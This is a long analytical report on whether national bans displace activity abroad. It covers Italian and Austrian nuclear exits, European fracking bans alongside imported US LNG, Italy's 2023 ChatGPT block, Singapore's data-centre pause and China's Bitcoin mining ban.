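Italy shut its last reactors in 1990, and Austria finished building one in 1978 but never started it. Both countries now buy electricity from neighbours that have reactors, but these imports alone don't show that the bans moved nuclear power across the border. Italy already imported a lot of electricity while its own reactors were running, and Austria was generally a net exporter for about twenty years after its vote against starting the reactor.

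### Italy's two votes

Italy opened three nuclear plants in the 1960s and a fourth, Caorso, in 1978. One of the older plants had already closed when the Chernobyl accident of 1986 turned public opinion against the other three.

On 8 November 1987 Italians voted on whether to repeal three legal provisions on nuclear power. Referendums of this kind can only repeal existing law, and none of the questions asked whether to close a plant. One provision let a committee of ministers choose a site when a region had failed to do so. Another provided payments to towns that accepted nuclear or coal plants. The third let Enel, the state electricity company, take part in nuclear projects abroad. Turnout was 65%, and voters repealed all three provisions.

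Italy gave up nuclear power gradually after the result, according to *Nuclear Power in Italy*, a profile by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The Latina plant closed in December 1987, and work stopped on a new reactor at Trino Vercellese. The government later converted an almost finished nuclear plant at Montalto di Castro to a conventional power station. In July 1990 it decided to permanently close Caorso and the old reactor at Trino, neither of which had generated electricity for several years.

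In May 2008 a later Italian government tried to reverse the exit, promising to start building reactors within five years. It wanted them to supply 25% of Italy's electricity by 2030. Enel and the French company EDF formed a joint venture to study at least four large reactors, and Enel expected the first to open in 2020. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended construction plans for at least a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). A referendum still went ahead that June, and more than 94% of voters chose to repeal about 70 legal measures that would have made new plants possible.

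### The source of Italy's imports

Italy is the world's second-largest net importer of electricity. In 2024 it imported 55.9 TWh and exported 4.9 TWh, according to International Energy Agency figures reproduced by World Nuclear Association. Its net imports of 51.0 TWh were about 18% of the 285 TWh it consumed. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Energy, from which countries is the energy imported to Italy?* gives a share of 16.3% because it divides the same 51 TWh by a total demand of 312 TWh, which presumably includes grid losses. It reports that 43.1% of the imports came from Switzerland and 41.6% from France.

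Italy is one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants, according to the Associated Press report *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026). The amount is difficult to determine because power from all the plants on a grid mixes, and nobody can trace it from a reactor to a user.

If imports are classified by contract, a supplier in Milan that buys the output of a French reactor is selling its customers nuclear power. But current spreads out over every available line, so some of the electricity that Italians buy in France enters through Switzerland and is metered at the border as Swiss. Analysts who trace physical flows usually treat each country as a pool in which domestic generation and imports mix, and assume that its exports have the same mix.

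Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* uses flow tracing to estimate that nuclear power made up 8.3% of Italian electricity consumption in 2024 and 9.3% in 2025. These percentages are rough, because the review's totals for Italian demand and trade are far above the official grid statistics. The World Nuclear Association puts the nuclear share at about 5%.

The treatment of the Swiss border alone could produce a gap of that size. In 2024 reactors generated about 67% of France's electricity and about 30% of Switzerland's. Applying those shares to the 55.9 TWh of imports, and ignoring the smaller suppliers, gives very different results depending on where the power from Switzerland is supposed to come from:

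| Assumed source of the power arriving from Switzerland | Nuclear imports in 2024 (TWh) | Share of Italian consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss dams only | 16 | 5% |
| The average Swiss power plant | 23 | 8% |
| French power passing through | 32 | 11% |

The displacement ratio depends on which plants would have generated less if Italy had bought less, and these figures don't measure that. French operators turn some reactors down when demand is weak, so Italian demand probably keeps nuclear output higher in those hours. At other times, as with Germany's imports, other plants meet the extra demand, in this case mostly dams and gas plants. Italian demand therefore probably adds much less nuclear output abroad than the 16 to 32 TWh in the table.

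### How much of the import dependence the exit caused

In the mid-1980s, with its reactors still running, Italy had net electricity imports of a little over 20 TWh a year, roughly a tenth of its consumption. By 1990 they had risen to about 35 TWh. Italy would probably have bought more from France even if it had kept its reactors, because France was then completing dozens of reactors ordered after the 1973 oil crisis and had cheap electricity to sell. The closures therefore may not account for most of the increase, even though it was only somewhat larger than the 9 TWh or so that Italy's reactors generated in their best year.

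The plants that closed were too small to explain much of today's trade. Latina and Trino dated from the 1960s and would very likely have closed by now anyway. Caorso was the only large one. The exit looks far more important if the comparison includes the reactors that Italy never finished or never started. The table assumes that each would have run at 80% of capacity:

| Plant | Capacity (megawatts) | Output (TWh a year) | Compared with net imports in 2024 |
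|---|---|---|---|
| Caorso | 850 | 6 | 12% |
| Montalto di Castro, two reactors | 1,964 | 14 | 27% |
| Six standard reactors planned in 1981 | 6,000 | 42 | 82% |

Together these reactors could have generated more than Italy's net imports, but Italy probably would not have built them all. In 1966 Enel had announced 12,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, but of the plants it ordered under that programme, only Caorso ever ran. Local opposition forced it to move or delay several others long before Chernobyl. A small prototype that Enel ordered in 1972 was not ready until 1988 and never operated. By late 1987 work had begun on only one of the six standard reactors. Caorso and Montalto are a more reasonable baseline, and together they would have generated about 20 TWh.

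Even those 20 TWh would not have reduced imports by the same amount. Gas plants generate 44% of Italy's own electricity, usually at a higher cost than power from across the Alps. An additional Italian reactor would have replaced gas first, and would have cut imports only when it brought Italian prices down to French levels. In Germany, too, additional imports covered only about a fifth of the nuclear output lost in the early years. A plausible guess is that the exit accounts for well under a quarter of Italy's net imports and has affected the country's fuel use more than its imports.

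The 2011 referendum probably had no effect on the 2024 figures. Enel wanted the same type of reactor that EDF was building at Flamanville in Normandy. EDF began construction in 2007 and connected the reactor to the grid only in December 2024. Enel did not expect to start building in Italy until 2015, so its first reactor would almost certainly still have been unfinished in 2024.

### Enel's reactors abroad

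Enel's foreign investments look more like displacement than the electricity imports do. The 1987 vote had ended Enel's right to join nuclear projects abroad, but a 2004 law allowed joint ventures with foreign companies. That year Enel bought 66% of Slovakia's main power company, which owned four reactors. In 2009 it raised its stake in the Spanish company Endesa, which part-owned most of the country's reactors, to 92%.

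Buying existing reactors changes their owner but adds no nuclear power. Enel also planned to finish two more reactors at Mochovce in Slovakia, begun in the 1980s. Enel's money may have helped to complete them, but Slovakia had its own reasons for wanting the reactors.

The Flamanville case is clearer, because the reactor would evidently have gone ahead without Italian money. Enel agreed in November 2007 to take a 12.5% share, but EDF had said earlier that year that it would build the reactor alone. EDF continued the project after Enel withdrew in December 2012 and recovered the €613 million it had paid in.

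### Austria's unused reactor

Austria's only nuclear power plant stands at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 30 kilometres upstream from Vienna. It was the first of three that the country planned, and with a capacity of 692 megawatts it would have supplied about a tenth of Austria's electricity. The plant was complete by 5 November 1978, when the government held a referendum on whether to start it. Of almost 3.2 million votes, 50.47% were against, a margin of about 30,000.

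The result was so close that almost any factor could have decided it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of the reactor. He stayed in office and won the next year's election.

Austria's parliament banned the use of nuclear fission for energy supply on 15 December 1978. Some politicians wanted to repeal the law, but their efforts faded after Chernobyl, and in 1999 parliament put the ban into the constitution. Power companies meanwhile built a coal-fired station at Dürnrohr, close to the unused Zwentendorf reactor. Zwentendorf later became a training site and a source of spare parts for German reactors of the same design.

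Austria gets most of its electricity from hydropower, and until about 2000 it usually exported more than it imported. Since then consumption has outgrown generation, and the country has been a net importer in most years. It tends to export in summer, when rivers are high, and to import in winter, mainly from Germany and the Czech Republic.

The vote at first led Austria to generate power at home from coal instead of nuclear, and any effect on imports came a generation later. Zwentendorf could have generated almost 5 TWh a year, enough to cover a large part of Austria's net imports in a typical year of the 2010s. That comparison overstates the vote's effect on imports, because Austria might not have built the coal plant if the reactor had been running, and the coal plant also reduced the need for imports until it stopped burning coal in 2019.

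### The campaign against Temelín

Austrians also opposed nuclear power across the border. The Czech Republic started the first of two reactors at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from Austria, in October 2000, and Austrian protesters blocked border crossings. That December the two governments agreed at Melk, in Austria, to exchange safety information and have the plant's environmental effects reviewed. In January 2002 more than 900,000 Austrians signed a petition asking their government to veto Czech membership of the European Union unless Temelín closed.

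The Austrian government did not use its veto, and the Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004. Both Temelín reactors are still running. Czechoslovakia had begun building the plant in the 1980s for its own needs, so it did not replace Zwentendorf. Unlike the foreign buyers of North American wheat, Austria had little commercial influence, because the Czechs had plenty of other customers for the electricity.

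### What the Austrian labels change

EU trade rules make it hard for a member country to refuse nuclear electricity, so Austria has tried to keep it out of its retail market by regulating labels. Since 2015, suppliers have not been allowed to label any of the electricity they sell to consumers as being of unknown origin. They must show its source with guarantees of origin, which are certificates that a power plant receives for each megawatt-hour it generates. Suppliers avoid nuclear certificates, so the official retail mix contains no nuclear power.

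A guarantee of origin can be sold separately from the electricity. Suppose an Austrian supplier buys 100 megawatt-hours on the wholesale market on a winter night, when Czech reactors and German coal plants are running. It also buys 100 certificates from a dam in Norway, so its customers' bills show hydroelectric power. Buying the certificates does not change how much the reactors, coal plants or dam generate. On paper, the Norwegians who live near the dam can no longer claim its output, and the average mix for customers without certificates contains more nuclear and fossil power.

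The labels earn owners of renewable plants a little extra money, and customers can choose which producers receive it. If certificates were expensive enough, they would encourage companies to build more wind turbines and dams, which could eventually reduce nuclear or fossil output. For most of the past decade, however, a certificate has cost only a small fraction of the price of the electricity. The rules keep nuclear labels out of the retail market, but nuclear electricity can still be sold there. A reactor at Temelín can sell into the same wholesale market at the same price whether or not Austrians accept its certificates.

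### Italy's new law and Austria's position in 2026

Italy's parliament voted in 2026 to allow nuclear power again. The Chamber of Deputies approved the government's bill on 4 June by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate gave final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law gives the government twelve months to write decrees on licensing, safety, waste and the choice of locations, but does not itself authorise any plants or choose any sites.

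That period ends in October 2027. On 2 December 2026 the environment and energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, told the Chamber that officials were finishing the main drafts and would begin discussing them with other ministries that month, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Nucleare* reported. He wants to complete the legal framework before the current parliament ends.

The government favours small modular reactors, a type still under development that companies would build largely in factories. Pichetto Fratin has suggested that the first could open in 2033 or 2034, but the law sets no date. EDF, its subsidiary Nuward and several Italian companies hope to have one running in Italy by 2035, according to World Nuclear News. These dates may slip, as they did at Flamanville. Italy also has no permanent store for the radioactive waste it already holds, because no place that officials consider suitable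 has agreed to take it.

Voters could intervene again. *Ritorno al nucleare* (Limoncelli, 2026) reported in June that Italians were already debating another referendum. A third defeat for nuclear power is less certain than the 2011 result would suggest. In a 2023 poll cited by the World Nuclear Association, 39% of Italians supported using nuclear energy and 36% opposed it.

Austria has kept its constitutional ban and has gone to court over reactors in other countries. In 2020 it lost a case against British subsidies for the Hinkley Point C plant. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in its favour and annulled the European Commission's approval of Hungarian state aid for two new reactors at Paks. The Commission had not properly checked whether Hungary could award the contract to a Russian company without a tender. The ruling was based on procurement law and gave Austria no general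 right to stop a neighbour from building reactors.

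## Fracking bans and imported gas

France, Germany and Britain stopped companies from fracking shale at home, but European companies import large amounts of American gas, most of it from fracked wells. This has led to a complaint similar to the one about Italy and Austria, which have no working nuclear plants but buy electricity from neighbours that do. The fracking bans probably caused little of the gas trade. Poland never banned fracking, but the companies that drilled there found too little gas to sell profitably, and Poland now buys American gas too.

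### What each country banned

To frack a well, a company pumps in water, sand and chemicals at a pressure high enough to crack the surrounding rock. The sand holds the cracks open so that gas can flow out. Porous sandstone may need only a little fracking, or none, but shale is so dense that hardly any gas escapes until a company fractures it, usually many times along a horizontal well.

France was the first country to ban fracking, according to a report by its Assemblée nationale. *LOI no 2011-835 du 13 juillet 2011* (Journal officiel, 2011) prohibits exploring for or producing oil and gas by drilling followed by hydraulic fracturing. The government revoked three permits held by Total and the American company Schuepbach but left 61 others in place, as a member of parliament pointed out in *Question écrite n° 123494* (Assemblée nationale). Most of these were for conventional oil and gas. The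 campaign group Les Amis de la Terre (2017) counted 16 permits that had involved unconventional deposits and complained that companies kept most of them by sending the same form letter promising not to frack.

Schuepbach challenged the law, and France's Constitutional Council upheld it in October 2013. The law originally allowed fracking experiments for research under public supervision. France removed that exception in 2017, when it also stopped issuing new permits to explore for oil and gas.

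Germany's parliament voted for a narrower ban on 24 June 2016, and it took effect in February 2017. Companies may not frack shale, clay, marl or coal seams for gas or oil. An earlier draft would have allowed shale fracking below 3,000 metres, according to Shale Gas Information Platform's *German parliament passed bill on hydraulic fracturing*. The final law had no such exception, but it permits up to four scientific test wells nationwide. Hart Energy reported that fracking for "tight" gas in deep sandstone, which companies had done in Germany for more than 30 years, also remains legal under stricter conditions. Parliament was supposed to reconsider the shale ban in 2021 and left it in place.

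The British government announced a moratorium on fracking in England on 2 November 2019. *Government ends support for fracking* (UK government) describes it as a presumption against issuing further consents until there is compelling new evidence on safety. Scotland and Wales already had their own restrictions. The English moratorium covers only fracking in shale that uses more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total. Companies can still fracture other rocks or use less fluid. *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (Hayhurst, 2026) reports that in September 2026 companies were seeking to do so at three sites in Yorkshire and Lincolnshire.

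Prime Minister Liz Truss lifted the moratorium on 22 September 2022, during an energy crisis, and her successor Rishi Sunak restored it five weeks later. No company fracked a shale well in between, but by the time the moratorium returned, the wholesale gas price had still fallen by more than two-thirds from its August record, according to S&P Global (2022).

None of these restrictions applied to imports. European companies could buy fracked gas from abroad, much as European farmers could buy genetically modified soya.

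### From Russian pipelines to American tankers

Austria began buying Soviet gas by pipeline in 1968, and West Germany, Italy and France followed in the 1970s. By 2021 the European Union was importing about 140 billion cubic metres (bcm) a year through Russian pipelines, roughly 40% of all its gas imports. Russia cut deliveries in stages after invading Ukraine in February 2022. Explosions wrecked most of the Nord Stream pipelines to Germany that September, and the route through Ukraine closed at the start of 2025. Less than 20 bcm of Russian gas came by pipeline that year. The EU has since passed a law to end the remaining Russian gas imports by late 2027.

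Liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that tankers can carry it, filled much of the gap. The EU bought about 20 billion cubic meters (bcm) of American LNG in 2021 and about 80 bcm in 2025. American LNG made up more than half of the EU's LNG imports in 2025 and about a quarter of all its gas imports. Shale wells produce nearly 80% of American gas, so roughly 60 bcm of the EU's imports that year was fracked shale gas.

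EU gas consumption also fell by about 80 bcm between 2021 and 2024, because high prices closed factories and led households to use less, and because wind and solar output grew. This drop was larger than the increase in gas imports from the United States.

### A French contract in Texas

In 2020 the French energy company Engie was negotiating a 20-year contract worth about $7 billion to buy LNG from Rio Grande, an export plant that the American company NextDecade planned to build near Brownsville, Texas. Much of the gas would come from fracked wells in the Permian Basin, where oil companies were leaking and burning off large amounts of it. Campaigners and the French government, which owned nearly a quarter of Engie, objected. Engie ended the talks that November.

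On 2 May 2022, less than ten weeks after the Russian invasion, Engie signed a 15-year contract with the same project to buy 1.75 million tonnes a year, about 2.4 bcm or 7% of French consumption. NextDecade was promising to capture carbon dioxide at the plant, which partly answered the objections of 2020, but in August 2024 it withdrew its application for the capture equipment. Environmental groups, the nearby city of Port Isabel and a local tribe had challenged the plant's permit in court and won a ruling against it the same month, but construction continued and the federal regulator later approved the plant again.

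France's fracking ban had been in force for nine years when Engie walked away from a deal to buy fracked gas, and for almost eleven when it signed one. The loss of Russian gas can explain why Engie changed its mind, but the ban can't, because it was the same both times. The French government had also shown in 2020 that it could block such a purchase, at least by a company it partly owned.

Under the contract, Engie takes ownership of each cargo in Texas and can sell it wherever the price is highest. The contract therefore supports American production even if none of the gas reaches France.

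### Poland without a ban

Poland is the best available evidence of what might have happened in the other countries if they had not banned fracking. Its government was eager for shale gas because the country bought most of its gas from Russia. In 2011 the US Energy Information Administration estimated that Poland had 5.3 trillion cubic metres of recoverable shale gas, the most in Europe, and large American companies took out licences.

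Companies drilled about 70 wells in Poland and fracked fewer than half of them. The rock was deep and rich in clay, which makes it harder to crack, and the test wells produced too little gas to pay for themselves. Each well also cost far more than an American one. In 2012 the Polish Geological Institute put the most likely recoverable amount at 0.35 to 0.77 trillion cubic meters, about a tenth of the first EIA estimate. ExxonMobil left that year. Chevron and ConocoPhillips, the last of the large American companies, left in 2015.

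Slow permits and tax disputes also discouraged investors, and the oil price collapsed in late 2014, which made companies everywhere cut back on exploration. But these problems don't explain why gas flowed poorly from the wells that companies did complete. Poland eventually replaced Russian gas with a pipeline from Norway and with LNG, much of it American.

The EIA's 2013 estimates allow a rough comparison between Poland and the three countries with restrictions:

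| Country | Recoverable shale gas, EIA 2013 (tcm) | People per square kilometre | Shale fracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 4.2 | 120 | Never banned; no commercial production |
| France | 3.9 | 120 | Banned in 2011 before any shale gas test |
| Britain | 0.7 | 280 (England 440) | Three wells fracked by 2019; no commercial production |
| Germany | 0.5 | 235 | Banned in 2017; no commercial production |

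Estimates of shale gas are very uncertain before anyone has drilled. In 2013 the British Geological Survey estimated that the Bowland shale in northern England, Britain's most promising area, contained 23 to 65 trillion cubic metres of gas, while a 2019 analysis put the figure near 4 trillion, according to LSE's *What are the potential reserves of shale gas in the UK?*. Companies could expect to extract only a small part of either amount.

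High population density is a common explanation for Europe's failure to copy the American shale boom. It is a good explanation for England, where a 2014 industry plan called for 4,000 wells, but a weaker one for countries such as France and Poland, which are about as densely populated as Pennsylvania, one of the largest American producers of shale gas.

Ownership of the gas may matter more. American landowners often own the minerals under their land, so a farmer can lease them to a drilling company and collect a share of the revenue. In Britain and Poland the state owns the gas, and in France and Germany the state decides who may extract it. People living near a European well put up with the lorries and noise but usually receive little of the money, which gives them reason to object. Their opposition would have slowed drilling even where it was legal.

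### How much gas the bans prevented

The English moratorium probably stopped the most advanced fracking project. Cuadrilla had fracked two horizontal wells at Preston New Road, near Blackpool, and said in October 2019 that early results from one were very encouraging (Fortune, 2019). This is weak evidence because Cuadrilla was looking for investors and public support, but the company never had the chance to complete the tests.

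England banned fracking because of earthquakes, which can occur when fracking fluid makes an existing fault slip. English rules required a company to pause if it caused a tremor above magnitude 0.5, which is too weak for people to feel, and Cuadrilla complained that it could not test properly under this limit. On 26 August 2019, its site caused a magnitude 2.9 tremor that people felt across the area. In the United States and Canada, about 1% of fracking wells are linked to earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, according to a British Geological Survey review cited by LSE. The English results therefore seem to reflect either bad luck or difficult geology, and in either case a company would have struggled to drill thousands of wells there even without a ban.

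A 2020 review by Warwick Business School estimated that Britain might produce 90 to 330 billion cubic metres (bcm) of shale gas between 2020 and 2050. That averages 3 to 11 bcm a year, compared with British consumption of 70 to 80 bcm. The review used industry forecasts and stressed that Britain had no proven shale gas reserves. According to the review, British shale gas was also unlikely to lower gas prices, because traders can sell gas across borders.

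If the price stays the same, consumers burn about as much gas as before, and imports replace nearly all the gas that Britain doesn't produce. The import replacement share is then close to 100%, far above the 19% estimated for Germany's first reactor closures. The displacement ratio could also be high, because Norway's pipelines have little spare capacity and extra gas is likely to come by ship, often from American shale. But both ratios apply to lost output that may have been close to zero. An English industry would have had less than three years to grow before the 2022 crisis.

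Germany's law may have prevented even less. It permits test wells, which would have given companies a cheap way to learn about the shale, but no company applied to drill one. They may have seen little point in paying for tests without permission to produce afterwards. Output from Germany's older gas fields fell by more than half during the 2010s because the fields were running out, even though fracking for tight gas stayed legal.

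France is the hardest case to judge because it banned fracking before anyone could check the first estimate of its shale gas, which was almost as large as Poland's. French shale might have been as disappointing as Polish shale or much better.

The bans do not explain Europe's dependence on Russian gas. Most of the pipelines were built before the bans, and Britain got only about 4% of its gas from Russia in 2021. Even 11 bcm a year, the top of the Warwick range, would have equalled only 8% of the EU's Russian pipeline imports. The Netherlands gave up far more gas when it closed Groningen because of earthquakes. That conventional field had produced over 50 bcm in 2013.

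### Emissions from home-produced and imported gas

Imported LNG causes more emissions than the same amount of gas produced nearby, because liquefying and shipping it uses energy. Estimates of the difference vary widely. In 2013 David MacKay, chief scientist at Britain's energy department, and his colleague Timothy Stone compared the emissions from several kinds of gas for the government. In 2024 Robert Howarth, a scientist at Cornell University, published a much higher estimate for American LNG. All the figures below include emissions from burning the gas.

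| Gas | Emissions (grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour of heat) |
|---|---|
| Conventional gas (MacKay and Stone) | 199–207 |
| British shale gas (MacKay and Stone) | 200–253 |
| Imported LNG (MacKay and Stone) | 233–270 |
| American LNG (Howarth) | about 580 |

Most of the disagreement is about leaks of methane, the main component of natural gas. Methane breaks down fairly quickly, so a tonne of it causes about 83 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but about 30 times as much over 100 years. Burning a tonne of methane produces 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a 1% leak adds about 30% to the climate effect of burning the gas when measured over 20 years, and about 11% over 100 years.

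Howarth used the 20-year period and assumed that American wells and pipelines leaked nearly 3% of their gas. MacKay and Stone used 100 years, and most of Britain's LNG then came from conventional fields in Qatar. The choice of period depends on how much weight to give to warming in the next few decades, so there is no single correct one. Leakage also varies between American gas fields, so a single figure for all American LNG can mislead. The British shale figures are guesses, since they are for wells that nobody had drilled.

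The North Sea Transition Authority, Britain's oil and gas regulator, found in 2023 that producing and delivering LNG emitted almost four times as much as producing gas in the North Sea. The comparison leaves out burning the gas, which causes most of the emissions in both cases. Including those emissions reduces the difference to a little under 20%.

These comparisons assume that when a country produces its own gas, the same amount of imported gas stays in the ground. MacKay and Stone warned that the LNG might go to another customer instead, and global emissions could then rise. On their middle figures, home production lowers emissions only if at least 90% of the LNG it replaces is never produced. This calculation leaves out any coal that the diverted gas might replace. On Howarth's estimate, a much smaller share would have to go unproduced, because each cargo avoided would save far more emissions.

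The EU has also tried to regulate methane from imported gas. A 2024 law requires importers to show that foreign producers monitor their leaks to European standards, which could exclude the worst producers from the EU market. In July 2026, however, the European Commission recommended suspending penalties for violations after pressure from the gas industry, according to taz's *Nach Druck der Gas-Lobby* (2026).

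### Whether the bans were meant to cut demand

Opponents of fracking often reply that Europe should burn less gas, wherever it comes from. They argue that new wells would make this harder, because investors would want to recover their money over decades, and workers and local governments would come to depend on the industry. They see imports as a temporary problem.

The argument has some force, but governments passed these bans for other reasons. The German law was mainly about drinking water, and the English moratorium was about earthquakes. When ministers announced the moratorium, they said that Britain would still need gas for decades and would get it from other sources. A ban that protects a village in Lancashire from tremors has achieved its purpose even if the country imports all its gas, but it has also moved some of the noise, pollution and earthquake risk to people in Texas.

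A production ban reduces consumption only if it raises the price or changes what people buy. A small ban in a large gas market does neither, so other policies have to reduce demand. In September 2026, Germany adopted a plan to stop using oil, coal and gas by 2045, after similar plans in France and the Netherlands (Wettengel, 2026, *Germany presents fossil fuel transition plan, reaffirms 2045 climate target*).

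### The 2026 conflict with Iran

Gas prices rose again after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's LNG, most of it from Qatar, passed through the Strait of Hormuz, on Iran's coast. A shortage of Gulf LNG raises European prices even for gas from elsewhere, because Asian and European buyers compete for the same cargoes.

The crisis revived calls for European fracking. In August the Free Democrats, a German pro-business party with no seats in the federal parliament, called for more domestic gas production amid high prices and low storage levels, according to Tageblatt's *FDP fordert Ausbau der deutschen Gasgewinnung* (2026). The German analysis *Studie* (2026) had concluded in June that fracking could improve supply in the long term but would not relieve current shortages or noticeably lower prices. The government chose tax cuts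 and a fuel price cap instead, according to Euronews' *Germany cuts energy tax and extends fuel price cap in 2027* (2026), and the shale ban remains.

In a British parliamentary debate in September, Richard Tice of the right-wing party Reform UK called shale gas the country's most valuable economic treasure. He argued that companies would not have invested more than £200 million unless they believed the reserves were very considerable. They may well have believed it, but companies that believed the same about Poland's reserves lost their money there.

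On 4 November 2026, the government introduced the Energy Independence Bill to block fracking permanently (Holder, *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026). Ministers say it will end new licences that companies could use for shale gas, while the moratorium continues to cover existing ones. They have refused to include low-volume fracking in the ban. Northern Ireland's Assembly went further on 30 November, when it passed a bill to end all onshore oil and gas licensing (4ni, *Assembly Backs Onshore Oil And Gas Bill*, 2026).

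## Restrictions on chatbots, data centres and cryptocurrency mining

Computing crosses borders more easily than gas, because customers can use a distant data centre over the internet. Countries that banned fracking could still import gas, but only through pipelines and terminals that took years to build. Since 2019, Singapore has paused approvals of data centres, China has banned Bitcoin mining and Italy has briefly blocked ChatGPT. The United States has also tried to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in third countries.

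### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI had released four months earlier. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting large amounts of personal data to train the chatbot. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. This was a ban on use, since OpenAI did not develop ChatGPT in Italy.

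Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the block's effect on programmers using records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Their difference-in-differences analysis compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. On the first two working days of the block, users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to publish a release, a version of a program that others can install. They found no significant effect over the next three working days.

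Only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, so the 50% fall among roughly 960 Italians amounts to about a dozen fewer releases a day. Their total activity on the site did not fall significantly, and no measure fell significantly for users without an organisation.

A larger version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced this result. It followed more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison group. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italians resolved fewer GitHub issues (bug reports and requests). Users with newer accounts, a proxy for less experience, were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the block. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with its mistakes or distracting them. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of GitHub, found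 an 8.7% fall in Italian output just after the block. Because the results differ so much, the safest reading is that the disruption was small and depends on which kind of work is counted.

Many Italians looked for a way round the block. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another country, so that the user appears to be there. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index, and they averaged 21 points above the expected level over the week. The number of people using hard-to-detect connections to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%. *Beyond Code* found that VPN searches returned to normal once the block ended, so the block probably caused the increase.

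People who search for a VPN may not use one, though, and many employers prohibit VPNs on work computers. Programmers could also switch to AI tools that the authority had not blocked, including GitHub's coding assistant Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard. Neither study can separate hidden use of ChatGPT from switching to these tools. Both also concern a four-week ban on an early chatbot. A company that would tolerate a few weeks without ChatGPT, or ignore employees who evaded the block, might behave differently under a permanent ban with fines.

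### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the electricity and water they used. It did so without passing a law. According to BeBeez, companies found that they could not get permits, and government agencies acknowledged the pause only in late 2020. Singapore resumed approvals in 2022. During the pause, companies finished projects that already had permission. JLL, a property consultancy, lists three centres that opened in 2021 and one of Google's that opened in August 2022.

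The industry measures data centres by the electrical power their computers can draw. Singapore had about 1,000 megawatts in 2021, according to a minister's answer cited in Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022). The Edge Singapore says the pause capped capacity at 1,400 megawatts.

The Malaysian state of Johor is across a narrow strait from Singapore. w.media's *Johor* puts its data-centre capacity at 10 megawatts at the start of 2021 and more than 1,500 in 2024. The 2024 figure comes from the research firm DC Byte (2024) and includes centres that companies were still building or had only begun to plan, so much less than 1,500 megawatts was running. DC Byte describes Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam as spillover markets of the Singapore pause.

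Singapore's earlier growth gives a rough idea of how much capacity could have moved abroad. It added 768 megawatts between 2015 and 2020, or about 150 a year, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. At that pace, a three-year pause would have prevented about 450 megawatts of growth. Even if all of that had gone to Johor (a displacement ratio of 100%), it would make up less than a third of Johor's 1,500 megawatts.

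The estimate depends on when the restriction effectively ended. Singapore reopened cautiously and did not announce plans for at least 300 more megawatts until May 2024, according to Linklaters. If the whole period from 2019 to early 2024 counts as restricted, the loss is about 750 megawatts, or half of Johor's total. Without the restriction, Singapore might also have grown faster than before, since demand for computing was rising everywhere.

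Johor also had abundant land, cheaper power and good connections to Singapore, according to Rajah & Tann's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024). Singapore, a crowded island, would have struggled to fit many of the largest new sites even if it had kept issuing permits. Chinese demand also contributed, and would have existed whatever Singapore did. Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) explains that Chinese technology firms dominate the market for rented computing in South-East Asia because American rules limit the chips they can buy at home.

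Johor had almost no data-centre capacity two years into Singapore's pause, and the Chinese operator GDS began building its large campus there only in April 2022, the year Singapore reopened. A delayed spillover is plausible, because data centres take time to plan and projects with earlier permits kept Singapore supplied for a while. But Johor's boom also coincided with the surge in demand for AI, which could also explain it. The pause probably brought foreign operators to Johor sooner and caused a substantial part of its early growth. Land, power and Chinese customers would probably have produced much of the rest anyway.

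### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners use specialised computers to compete to solve a numerical puzzle. The winner of each round adds a batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and receives new bitcoins. Miners need cheap electricity and an internet connection, but they don't need to be near customers, and they can ship their machines abroad.

China had about half of the world's mining power before the government acted, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. Authorities began closing mines in the spring of 2021 and banned mining completely that September. Estimates from the University of Cambridge show an abrupt change:

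| Share of world mining power | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

Nobody observes the location of every mining machine. Most miners join pools, which combine their work and share out the rewards, and a pool can see the internet address from which each miner connects. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses location data from three or four pools to estimate each country's share of the whole network. These pools covered only 32 to 38% of world mining power, so the estimates are wrong if miners in other pools are spread differently across countries. Miners can also hide their location with a VPN, as the researchers acknowledged, according to CryptoNewz's *China’s Global Bitcoin Hashrate Share Leaps up from Zero to Over 21%*.

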